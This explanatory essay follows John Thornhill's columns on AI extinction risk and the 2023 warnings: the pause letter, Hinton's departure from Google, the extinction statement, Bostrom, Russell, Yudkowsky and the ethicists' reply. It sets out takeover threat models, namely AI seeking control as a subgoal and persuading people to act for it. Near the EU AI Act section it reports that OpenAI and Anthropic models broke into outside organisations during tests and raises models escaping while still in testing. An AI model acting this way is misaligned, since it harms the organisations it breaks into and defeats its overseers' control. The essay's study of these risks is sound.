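# John Thornhill on extinction risk from AI and the warnings of 2023

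## What were the 2023 warnings, and what had Thornhill written about AI risk before them?

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, where he writes a weekly column on the effects of technology. In the spring of 2023, some of the best-known people in artificial intelligence warned publicly that their field might end in catastrophe, and Thornhill wrote and broadcast about the warnings. The worst danger they had in mind was existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Much of the argument that followed was about how to weigh that risk against present harms, meaning damage AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, false information, lost jobs and concentrated corporate power.

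Thornhill came to the subject as a general reporter. He joined the FT in 1989, according to Media Focus, a podcast feed that carried an interview with him, and took up the innovation post in 2016. Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki, lists Moscow correspondent, Paris bureau chief, Asia editor and deputy editor among his earlier jobs on its speaker page, *John Thornhill*. He also founded Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups. The Ada Lovelace Institute names him as host of Tech Tonic, the FT's technology podcast, which began in November 2016.

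### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, dated its open letter 22 March 2023. The press took it up a week later, on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives the same date for Bengio's signature. Bengio founded Mila, a Quebec research institute, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize.

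The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and cover every important developer. If the labs would not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that would make any compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a lot to expect from six months' work, and a signatory could read "at least" as support for a much longer stop. The proposed pause did not extend to AI research in general. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and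 public money for safety research.

The signatories gave a mixture of reasons. Some of their questions were about present harms, such as whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs. They also asked whether we should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The reading list in the footnotes is similarly mixed, with both Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. To support their case, the signatories also cited OpenAI's statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The company had written that labs might at some point need independent review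 before training new systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now".

Besides Bengio, the prominent signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. A few DeepMind research scientists also signed, but the institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose work the pause would have stopped. The organisers did not check names properly at first, and Yann LeCun of Meta was briefly listed although he had not signed. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

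### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, a 75-year-old vice-president at Google, did not sign. He had shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, the learning programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview about why he had left Google, and *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) summarised it the same day. Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done it anyway.

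Hinton gave several reasons for leaving Google. One was his age, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* from a conference where Hinton spoke that week. Another was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He also wanted to speak freely, which was the reason newspapers were most likely to misreport. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He was not leaving to attack the company, and he told the Times that it had behaved responsibly.

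Hinton had only recently changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). Brown attributes the change to two observations. Models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge. Many copies of one model can also run on different machines and immediately share what any one of them learns, whereas a person who has learnt quantum mechanics can pass it on only by slow teaching. In March he had told CBS that general-purpose AI might be twenty years away or less, though until quite recently he had guessed twenty to fifty.

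In the near term, Hinton feared that fake images and text would become so common that the average person could no longer tell what was true, and that AI would take jobs beyond what he called drudge work. His longer-term fear was about control. Machines lack people's built-in drives, but he expected that someone would eventually give a machine the ability to set its own subgoals. Because more control helps with almost any goal, the machine would tend to choose control as a subgoal. A machine much cleverer than us, trained on everything Machiavelli wrote, could then get its way by persuading people to act for it. Hinton thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

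Thornhill shared much of the letter-writers' fear but very little of their hope that the labs would pause, and he offered no remedy. He said developers should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them. But he thought it naive to expect them to stop, because Google has to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China.

### The extinction statement

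On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no deadline, policy or estimate of how likely extinction is. It was kept short deliberately. A brief preamble explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to show how many experts shared the concern.

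The statement contained so little to object to that it drew people who had not signed the letter. Hinton signed the statement, as did the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio, Russell and Bill Gates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that governments and industry should deal with misinformation and malicious use and also confront the threat to human existence. The signatures are good evidence that leading figures in the field shared the fear, but much weaker evidence of what any of them would give up to reduce the risk, since signing committed them to nothing.

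Thornhill's two main columns of that spring appeared on 30 March and 20 April. Both came after the pause letter but before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement.

### Bostrom's argument and its doubters

None of this can have been new to Thornhill. In July 2016 his *Artificial intelligence* (Thornhill, 2016) profiled Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had become an unlikely bestseller two years earlier. He uses the word to mean a machine that far surpasses human minds.

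Thornhill set out the case carefully. Bostrom told him that history is full of wars and plagues, but that people have never yet "permanently destroyed the entire future". If they did, the loss would include everyone who might have lived later, perhaps around other stars. Preventing even an unlikely catastrophe of this kind could therefore do more good than curing cancer or ending extreme poverty. AI came top of the institute's list of such threats because computers that can design computers might produce the next 40,000 years of inventions in a short period, and humanity would have one chance to keep control of what followed. Bostrom called this the control problem, and thought it difficult but solvable if enough mathematically gifted people started early. He also said it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence.

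The bluntest skeptic in the piece was an Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and would not be named. This person said runaway superintelligence would "not even be in the top 10" of existential threats and was a problem for the second half of the century. Other experts said a machine that thinks at all was still several breakthroughs away. Thornhill answered with two examples. The first, taken from Russell, was that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to do it the next day. The second was more recent. In 2014 the prediction was that a computer would need ten years to beat the best human player at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in two. Thornhill concluded that the field seemed to be moving faster than people had thought, though he also called human planning "fiendishly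 difficult" to replicate.

Thornhill didn't say whether he thought Bostrom was right, and he let Bostrom have the last word. His own unease was clearest on the question of ownership. He noted that much of the leading research went on inside private companies, and asked whether such technologies should be in the hands of rich and powerful businesses that cared more for commercial opportunity than for spreading knowledge. Bostrom had the opposite worry, that labs such as the newly founded OpenAI might publish too much. Thornhill also wrote that a debate was "already raging" over privacy and jobs, while discussion of the control problem was still growing. In 2016 he was treating present harms and existential risk as parts of one subject, and he didn't suggest that attention to one had to take attention from the other.

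Bostrom told Thornhill that the work he recommended made sense whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent: "The position is not sensitive to one's level of optimism." That is easy to accept when the proposal is to pay some researchers to study control, and Bostrom was asking for little more. He thought general regulation of AI "premature", although he saw a use for rules on self-driving cars, data privacy and surveillance. His reasoning is much harder to accept for a halt to the training of large models, as proposed in 2023. A halt requires large sacrifices, and whether they are justified depends heavily on whether the danger is nearer to 1 per cent or to 80.

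Eight months later Thornhill heard the opposite view from Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind of equal standing. Thornhill (2017), in *Philosopher Daniel Dennett on AI, robots and religion*, interviewed Dennett, who believed that a machine could in principle be conscious, since people are themselves "robots made of robots". Dennett granted that superintelligence was logically possible but called it a "pernicious fantasy" that distracted people from more pressing problems, above all their tendency to credit software with understanding it doesn't have. He wanted the law to hold users of AI systems liable for what the systems did, so that insurers would force manufacturers to disclose known weaknesses. Thornhill had therefore also heard a strong version of the complaint about distraction before it returned in 2023. Dennett later sounded far more alarmed. Carter (2024), in *Daniel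 Dennett’s last interview*, published an interview Dennett gave shortly before his death in 2024 under the warning that AI "could signal the end of human civilisation".

### Russell, and who decides what machines should want

Thornhill's fullest statement of his own views before 2023 is a column, reprinted in the NZ Herald, on Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). It opens with a care robot that has orders to feed the children. The robot finds the fridge empty, works out the nutritional value of the family cat, and cooks it. It has done what its owner asked, but the owner gave it one objective and left out everything else that people care about. Russell held that the whole field built its systems this way, and he called this approach the standard model of AI.

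The column also gives an example of deliberate abuse, in which a terrorist group sends a swarm of drones to kill everyone in a police uniform. Thornhill had already written about this kind of danger in a column on military robots, which the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reposted as *Arguments against the use of such machines by armed forces are blurred*. In it, he reported AI researchers' warning that cheap autonomous weapons could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

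After the cat and the drones, Thornhill turned to superhuman AI, which he thought was years or perhaps decades away. He wrote, in his own voice and without hedging, that solving the control problem could bring a golden age of abundance and that failing to solve it could mean human extinction. Russell feared that people would not take the control problem seriously until AI had caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Thornhill also described Russell as "something of an outlier" among AI researchers for sounding such alarms. That description no longer fitted by the end of May 2023, by which time Russell had signed the extinction statement along with Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading labs.

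Russell's remedy was to build machines that do not assume they know the goal. They would check in with people from time to time and try to satisfy human preferences, whereas existing systems pursued a fixed target. Thornhill saw the appeal but questioned the word "preferences". He asked who decides what they are, and how to weigh the wishes of the old against those of the young or of people not yet born. People also change their minds, as King Midas did, and others can manipulate what they want. With the right electrodes in the brain, he wrote, a person would probably press a pleasure button until death, as laboratory rats do. These are good objections, and better programming alone won't meet them, because someone still has to decide whose wishes even a perfectly obedient machine should obey.

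Thornhill noted that democracies and markets face the same difficulty, and he reported Russell's comparison of the fossil fuel industry to an AI system that had pursued profit and "outwitted the rest of the human race". He mentioned a course Russell was starting at Berkeley with philosophers and economists, and concluded that "AI is too important to be left solely to the computer scientists."

Thornhill applied the same thought to institutions in a column on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. The column's date is uncertain. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centred AI had proposed an expert board to set norms before companies released such models, and Thornhill favoured that kind of collective governance. Until it existed, he wrote, "it is far from clear that democracy will win".

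Shortly before the warnings, Thornhill stressed a present harm of AI rather than extinction. Media Masters' *John Thornhill* (2023), a podcast interview, came out on 9 March, less than three weeks before the pause letter made the news. The worry its producers picked out for their summary was deepfakes and how AI was making it almost impossible to tell truth from lies.

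## What did Thornhill make of the call for a pause?

Thornhill responded to the pause letter on 30 March 2023, the day after the press covered it, in his column *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train* (Thornhill, 2023). He treated the letter as the latest part of a very old argument about technology, and began with Prometheus, whose stolen fire could both warm and burn people. He reported the proposed six-month pause without backing or opposing it, and ended by asking for independent bodies that could audit AI companies. The Irish Times reprinted the column on 6 April.

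### The benefits he granted first

Thornhill presented two pieces of evidence for the optimists' case before he turned to the dangers. One was a post in which Bill Gates described watching in "awe" as OpenAI's model aced an advanced biology exam. According to the post, which a human resources association reprinted as SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates had set OpenAI the challenge in mid-2022 and expected it to take two or three years. OpenAI met it in a few months, with a model that got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. This is decent evidence that the models were improving faster than a well-informed outsider expected, but much weaker evidence for the enormous benefits Gates predicted in healthcare and education, since passing a biology exam is very different from treating patients.

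The other was a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise annual global GDP by 7 per cent. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) meant that yearly output would "eventually" be 7 per cent higher, not that it would grow by an extra 7 per cent every year. The effect depended on how capable AI became and how soon people adopted it. Thornhill kept the word "could" but omitted "eventually". The bank later forecast, in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, that a measurable effect on the American economy would begin only in that year, so it is too early to judge the estimate.

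### Did Google fire Gebru and Mitchell?

Before discussing the letter, Thornhill wrote that two former Google researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, were among the first to warn that the company's generative models incorporated society's biases, "but they were later fired". Google, however, has always maintained that Gebru resigned. He wrote that the letter then "amplified the alarm", although Gebru and Mitchell criticised it.

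Google confirmed in February 2021 that it had dismissed Mitchell, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. The company's statement, which appears in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Google did not say that her research was the reason. Mitchell said she had used automated software to search emails for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru.

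Gebru had left Google in December 2020. According to Fortune (2020), the company had asked her to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models, which the pause letter later cited. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints emails from both sides. Gebru complained that a senior manager had given her until the following week to retract the paper because of criticism in a confidential document whose authors she was not allowed to know. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, though the company required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted about the paper, and had written that she would otherwise leave and work on an end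 date. He said Google accepted "her decision to resign".

According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her work email before she got back. A magazine account posted by the University of Pittsburgh quotes the reply from Megan Kacholia, who had decided the paper's fate with Dean: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects."

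Gebru offered to leave later, on certain conditions, and Google ended her employment at once. Most readers would call that being fired.

Thornhill should still have added that Google called Gebru's departure a resignation. He also seems to suggest that Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs for warning about bias. That is plausible for Gebru, whose departure stemmed from a paper on the subject, though Google also objected to an email she had sent colleagues. The link is less direct for Mitchell, who was gathering evidence about Gebru's treatment when Google locked her out.

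### Moral panic and the lightning rod

Thornhill separated three strands in the controversy. He found it easiest to dismiss the moral panic that he said accompanies almost every new technology. He listed steam trains, electricity, cars and computers, and added that Church elders had at first opposed Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod for interfering with the "artillery of heaven". He concluded that it is generally better to debate how to use a commercially valuable technology than to curse its arrival.

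If we accept his account, the story shows that people have opposed useful inventions for bad reasons. It can't show how likely the next warning is to be wrong, because his list leaves out warnings that proved right, such as public health experts' objections to lead in petrol in the 1920s. The Rutherford story that Thornhill told in 2016 also supported the opposite lesson.

The lightning rod is also a poor analogy for AI. The elders objected that people had no business interfering with lightning, and no experiment could have settled that. The letter's signatories were predicting what machines might do, and several of them had helped to build the field. A faulty lightning rod may burn down a church, but the next builder can learn from it. Bostrom had argued that there would be only one chance to get superintelligence right.

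Thornhill never called the letter a moral panic and named nobody who was panicking, so the comparison does little to discredit the letter. His rule is more questionable, because it presupposes that the technology will arrive and leaves only its use open to debate. But the signatories were asking whether developers should build certain systems at all.

### Commercial motives

Thornhill also wrote that "commercial interests tend to coincide with moral stances". OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to work with others on safety. In 2019 it adopted a capped-profit structure, which let it raise venture capital and offer staff stock options. It then took large investments from Microsoft and became more closed. But Thornhill added that at least some of the criticism came from "rivals with an interest in slowing OpenAI's development".

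Thornhill didn't say which rivals he meant. Mostaque, whose company competed with OpenAI in image generation, would fit, and so would Musk, who launched a competing AI company later that year. The pause would have suited such rivals because it applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A company with weaker models could have kept training until it caught up, while OpenAI could not have trained anything stronger.

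None of this makes the warning false. If a builder says a competitor's bridge is unsafe, the sensible response is to inspect the bridge. Motive matters more when nobody can do the inspection and the public has to take someone's word, which was roughly the position with GPT-4. Even then, a speaker's motive is a reason to give the warning less weight and to look for people with less to gain, but not to believe the opposite.

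The optimists' claims should be discounted for self-interest too, but Thornhill didn't do this. Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's big investor. Goldman Sachs warns in its AI research, including Briggs (2023), *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, that it "does and seeks to do business with companies" the research covers and may have a conflict of interest. The wording is routine for a bank, but a reader who distrusts the letter because of Musk should be about as wary of Goldman's 7 per cent figure.

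### How much is expert worry worth?

Thornhill thought the most important strand was that many serious AI experts, who knew the latest breakthroughs well, were "genuinely concerned about the speed and direction of travel". This is the best argument in the column, though he does little to support it. His only figure is the letter's 1,100 signatures, which can't show what share of AI researchers were concerned because a petition counts only the people who agree with it. He also mentions no expert who disagreed, although he had interviewed Dennett and quoted Bostrom's anonymous critic, and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was a prominent sceptic.

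People who build AI systems are good witnesses on the "speed" of progress, since they see the results first and can compare them with their own earlier guesses. They have no comparable record on its "direction", which includes whether a more capable machine would escape human control and how governments and companies would respond. Knowing how to train a neural network helps with the question of control, but hardly at all with predicting what governments and companies would do.

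Disagreement among experts is informative, even though a newspaper reader can't simply defer to them. If a sizeable number of qualified engineers thought a bridge might collapse and the rest thought it sound, ignoring the first group would be reckless, and the case for inspecting the bridge would be strong even if the case for demolishing it was not. Something similar seems right for AI in March 2023. The experts' worry was enough to justify examining the models closely, which might also have settled some of the disagreement, but it was weaker support for anything as drastic as a halt.

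Thornhill said that Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon were shrinking their ethics teams, which magnified the experts' concerns. These cuts are a fair reason to doubt that companies will police themselves. But they have little bearing on how dangerous the technology is, and the teams worked largely on problems like bias, so the cuts strengthen the case about present harms more than the case about existential risk.

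### Auditors, with or without a pause

Thornhill agreed with Gates that market forces alone would not fix social inequities, and he was unimpressed by what governments had done so far. Britain had just published draft rules it called pro-innovation, and the EU was preparing what he called a stiffer "directive". (It became a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without the national laws a directive needs.) He compared these efforts to "waving a small red flag at an accelerating train". He wrote that the leading companies should expect a far fiercer public backlash unless they could "credibly prove" that their models were designed to align with humanity's best interests. Expert independent institutions with the power to audit the companies' algorithms and restrict their use should, he wrote, be "next on the agenda".

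The column ends there. Thornhill supported the outside auditors that the Future of Life Institute had asked for, but did not endorse the pause. The Irish Times went further and headed its own editorial "time to pause".

His version is easier to defend, for the reasons above, but it has two gaps. An auditor needs something to measure, and in 2023 nobody had a test that could prove a model was aligned with humanity's best interests. Thornhill had raised a version of this problem when he asked whose preferences Russell's machines should satisfy. The second gap is that he spoke of restricting the use of algorithms, while the letter was about training them. Controlling use may be enough for biased hiring software, but it may come too late for a system that can do damage before its developer releases it.

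The EU now has powers close to those Thornhill asked for, though by late November 2026 it had publicly used only the mildest of them. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to source code. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover, but the Commission says in its guidance that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during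 tests, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In November the Commission was still asking both companies for details, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes. The AI Office is independent of the companies but belongs to the EU's executive, and the 60 outside experts on its Scientific Panel have an advisory role, according to the Commission's notice on enforcement (2026). Supporters of an open letter that Uuk summarises, including Russell, complain that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

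## How did he weigh a remote catastrophe against present harms?

Thornhill returned to the subject on 20 April 2023 in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. He discussed the dispute between people who feared a future catastrophe and people who thought this fear distracted from present harms. He argued that policymakers should take both concerns seriously, enforcing existing law against the immediate problems and debating much more radical measures for the distant ones. This is a sensible start, but he said very little about how much society should give up to avoid a danger of unknown size.

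### Good's intelligence explosion

The word "docile" comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

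Thornhill dated these speculations to 1964, the year Good finished revising the paper, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He kept the condition about docility, which most people who quote the passage leave out, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. But he omitted the paper's first sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good later changed his mind, for a reason that would have suited Thornhill's column about an AI race well. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy of the note.

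Good's first step is hard to fault, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. The speed of the explosion is much less clear. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and a new design might need chips, electricity and slow experiments no matter how clever the designer is.

Thornhill thought the idea was no longer fantastical because of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and because of a conversation with the founder of a leading AI company, whom he didn't name. The founder said that Good's machine might still be a few conceptual breakthroughs away, but that it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to believe AGI might arrive by 2030. This is weak evidence, because a founder benefits when people expect great things of AI, and "not absolutely crazy" could mean a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance. AGI is also a lower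 bar than Good's machine, since it only has to match people. Even so, later progress has made the remark look more plausible. In the four years before Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the software written at the big AI firms. This falls short of an intelligence explosion, but code is a large part of what goes into the next model.

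### Yudkowsky's prediction

Thornhill chose Eliezer Yudkowsky to represent the most alarmed people. Yudkowsky was research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI. He had explained in a TIME article on 29 March that he hadn't signed the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people. He thought a machine much cleverer than us that didn't care would use the world, including the atoms in our bodies, for its own purposes, and that we would lose any contest with it. Like Bostrom, he thought people would get only one chance to get it right. He believed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so he considered a six-month pause nearly useless. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception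 for armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved.

Thornhill fairly quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that, under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". But he called it "hyperventilating talk" and gave none of Yudkowsky's reasons, so a reader of the column can't tell whether there is an argument behind it. A complaint about Yudkowsky's tone doesn't count against his premises, because if they are true, the tone is about right. A better objection is that Yudkowsky was too confident. For instance, he assumed that developers would get no useful practice on weaker systems that failed in similar ways, and it isn't obvious why they wouldn't.

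On policy, Thornhill made Yudkowsky sound milder than he was. Thornhill wrote of air strikes on data centres "that flouted a ban", which suggests a country breaking its word, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about countries that had never joined the agreement. Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. In notes he added over the next two days, he denied proposing the first use of nuclear weapons and conceded that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

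### The ethics researchers' reply

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on language models the pause letter had cited, made the opposing case. They published their reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but said it ignored harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was polluting public information, and a few people were gaining a great deal of power. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds made matters worse by encouraging people to trust chatbots and to blame the machine for what its builders had done.

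The ethicists called for regulation. Coldewey's *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* quotes their demand that companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants, artists and the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems. They said the AI race was the result of decisions "driven by the profit motive", and rejected the idea that the only choice was how fast to run it.

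Thornhill quoted the reply accurately, but he joined two passages that are far apart in the original. In his version, the researchers warn against a fantasised "utopia or apocalypse" and then ask people to focus on the practices of "the companies claiming to build them". "Them" seems to mean utopias and apocalypses there, but in the original it means imaginary "powerful digital minds". A reader of the column would miss that the researchers were denying that the companies were building minds at all.

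He also said that critics of this kind think AGI may remain a fantasy forever. In their reply, Gebru and her three colleagues called digital minds imaginary but gave no reason to think they would remain imaginary, which is the weakest part of their case. Thornhill reported that Yudkowsky wanted air strikes but didn't mention that Gebru and her colleagues wanted disclosure rules.

### Are the two camps arguing about different things?

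John Tasioulas, director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, told Thornhill that the "AI safety crowd" and the "AI ethics crowd" appeared to be "engaged in internecine warfare". The safety camp worries mainly that advanced AI will escape human control, and the ethics camp worries mainly about AI's social harms and the power of the companies behind it. Tasioulas suggested that they were mostly arguing about different things. He said the safety camp sees the technology as the problem and wants a technical solution, while the ethics camp wants people to consider AI's wider social and economic setting.

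This is partly right. A person can believe both that today's models entrench bias and that a later one could escape control. But Tasioulas makes the quarrel sound more like a misunderstanding than it was. The camps disagreed about the factual question of whether anything like a powerful digital mind was coming, and about whether warning of one was itself harmful.

Thornhill's description of the safety camp as seeking technical solutions also fits badly, because Yudkowsky wanted a treaty backed by force.

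Tasioulas was not neutral, since he worries mostly about the near term, according to the University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI*. Even so, the day after Thornhill's column appeared, he called it a "Good piece" on Twitter and quoted its line about the madness of relying on private companies.

### Existing law now, a Cern for AI later

For the immediate risks, Thornhill wanted every regulator to work out how AI might affect its field, enforce the existing rules on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and consider updating them. These were modest steps that regulators could start immediately. For the longer-term risks, he wanted a debate on "more radical approaches" and took two from Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whose essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* had just appeared in the FT. Hogarth proposed that legislators question the heads of the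 AI labs under oath about safety, and that governments create an international agency to research AGI, modelled on Cern, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, complained that competing companies were taking decisions that could affect every life on Earth, with no democratic oversight and very little work on safety. By his count, fewer than 100 people at the main AGI labs worked in 2021 on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that fit human values. DeepMind assigned 2 per cent of its staff to it and OpenAI about 7 per cent.

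In a thought experiment called the Island, Hogarth imagined experts working on the most powerful systems inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Building such a system anywhere else would be illegal, and a company could sell one only after it had been proved safe. He cited Cern as evidence that governments can run dangerous research jointly and without a profit motive.

Thornhill called the agency "a smart idea", though he found it hard to imagine governments creating it quickly. He thought it would "nullify" the private race, but it could do so only with the ban, which he didn't mention. Without a ban, an international laboratory would be one more competitor, and probably a slow one. The comparison with Cern is also imperfect, because governments share the results of particle physics easily when a new particle has almost no commercial or military value. AGI would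 have enormous value of both kinds, so each member would have a strong reason to keep a private project going at home.

Nobody has built the laboratory Hogarth proposed. In June 2023 the British government appointed him to chair a new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests models that the companies still build themselves.

### Can a remote possibility justify radical measures?

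Thornhill ended by saying it was madness to leave society's interests to private companies pursuing "the possibility, however remote, of AGI". The phrase "however remote" is odd because he began the column by saying Good's machine no longer seems fantastical. It also describes only the chance that AGI arrives. The danger depends on the chance that AGI would go badly if it came, too, and Thornhill estimated neither probability.

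The estimates matter a great deal for radical measures. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. With about eight billion people alive, the policy would save 800,000 lives in expectation if the chance was one in a thousand, but less than one life if it was one in a billion. Most people would call both chances remote, yet the first would justify a large sacrifice and the second almost none. Counting all the people who might live in future, as Bostrom does, makes the expected loss so large that nearly any probability seems enough to justify radical measures, and many people take that as a reason to distrust the calculation.

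Thornhill can argue in his defence that some of his proposals require little. Questioning executives under oath is easy and might even improve the estimates. But putting all AGI research into one laboratory would mean closing or absorbing some of the world's most valuable research projects, and justifying that would take a much better argument than that the danger can't be ruled out.

Yudkowsky would reject the premise that the catastrophe is remote. He wrote that he meant the obvious outcome, not "maybe possibly some remote chance". This is the safety camp's best reply, because an argument from a likely disaster doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, only on good reasons to think the disaster likely. But the safety camp then has to win the argument about likelihood, which Thornhill meant to avoid by writing "however remote".

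### Do the two concerns compete?

Several critics of the pause letter thought that concern about remote risks drew attention away from present harms. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Neither offered evidence that the letter had diverted attention or money from anything. Hogarth believed the world could tackle both kinds of harm at once, given the billions companies were spending.

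Hogarth is probably right about money. If fewer than 100 people at the main labs worked on alignment, their work can't have been the reason bias research lacked funding. Most of the money was going into making models more capable. Attention is harder to judge, since a parliament can pass only so many laws in a year and newspapers have limited front-page space. But the fuss about the pause letter also gave Gebru and her colleagues a much larger audience for their reply. Thornhill's plan reduces the competition in practice by giving the immediate work to existing regulators and the long-term debate to legislators and diplomats.

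A more serious conflict is between the remedies. Hogarth's laboratory would concentrate the most powerful technology in the world in one institution, while the ethics camp mainly objects that too few people already have too much power. Forcing companies to publish their model architectures, as Gebru and colleagues wanted, would help outsiders hold them to account but could help competitors catch up and make the race harder to slow. Thornhill's advice to take both concerns seriously doesn't help a policymaker choose in these cases.

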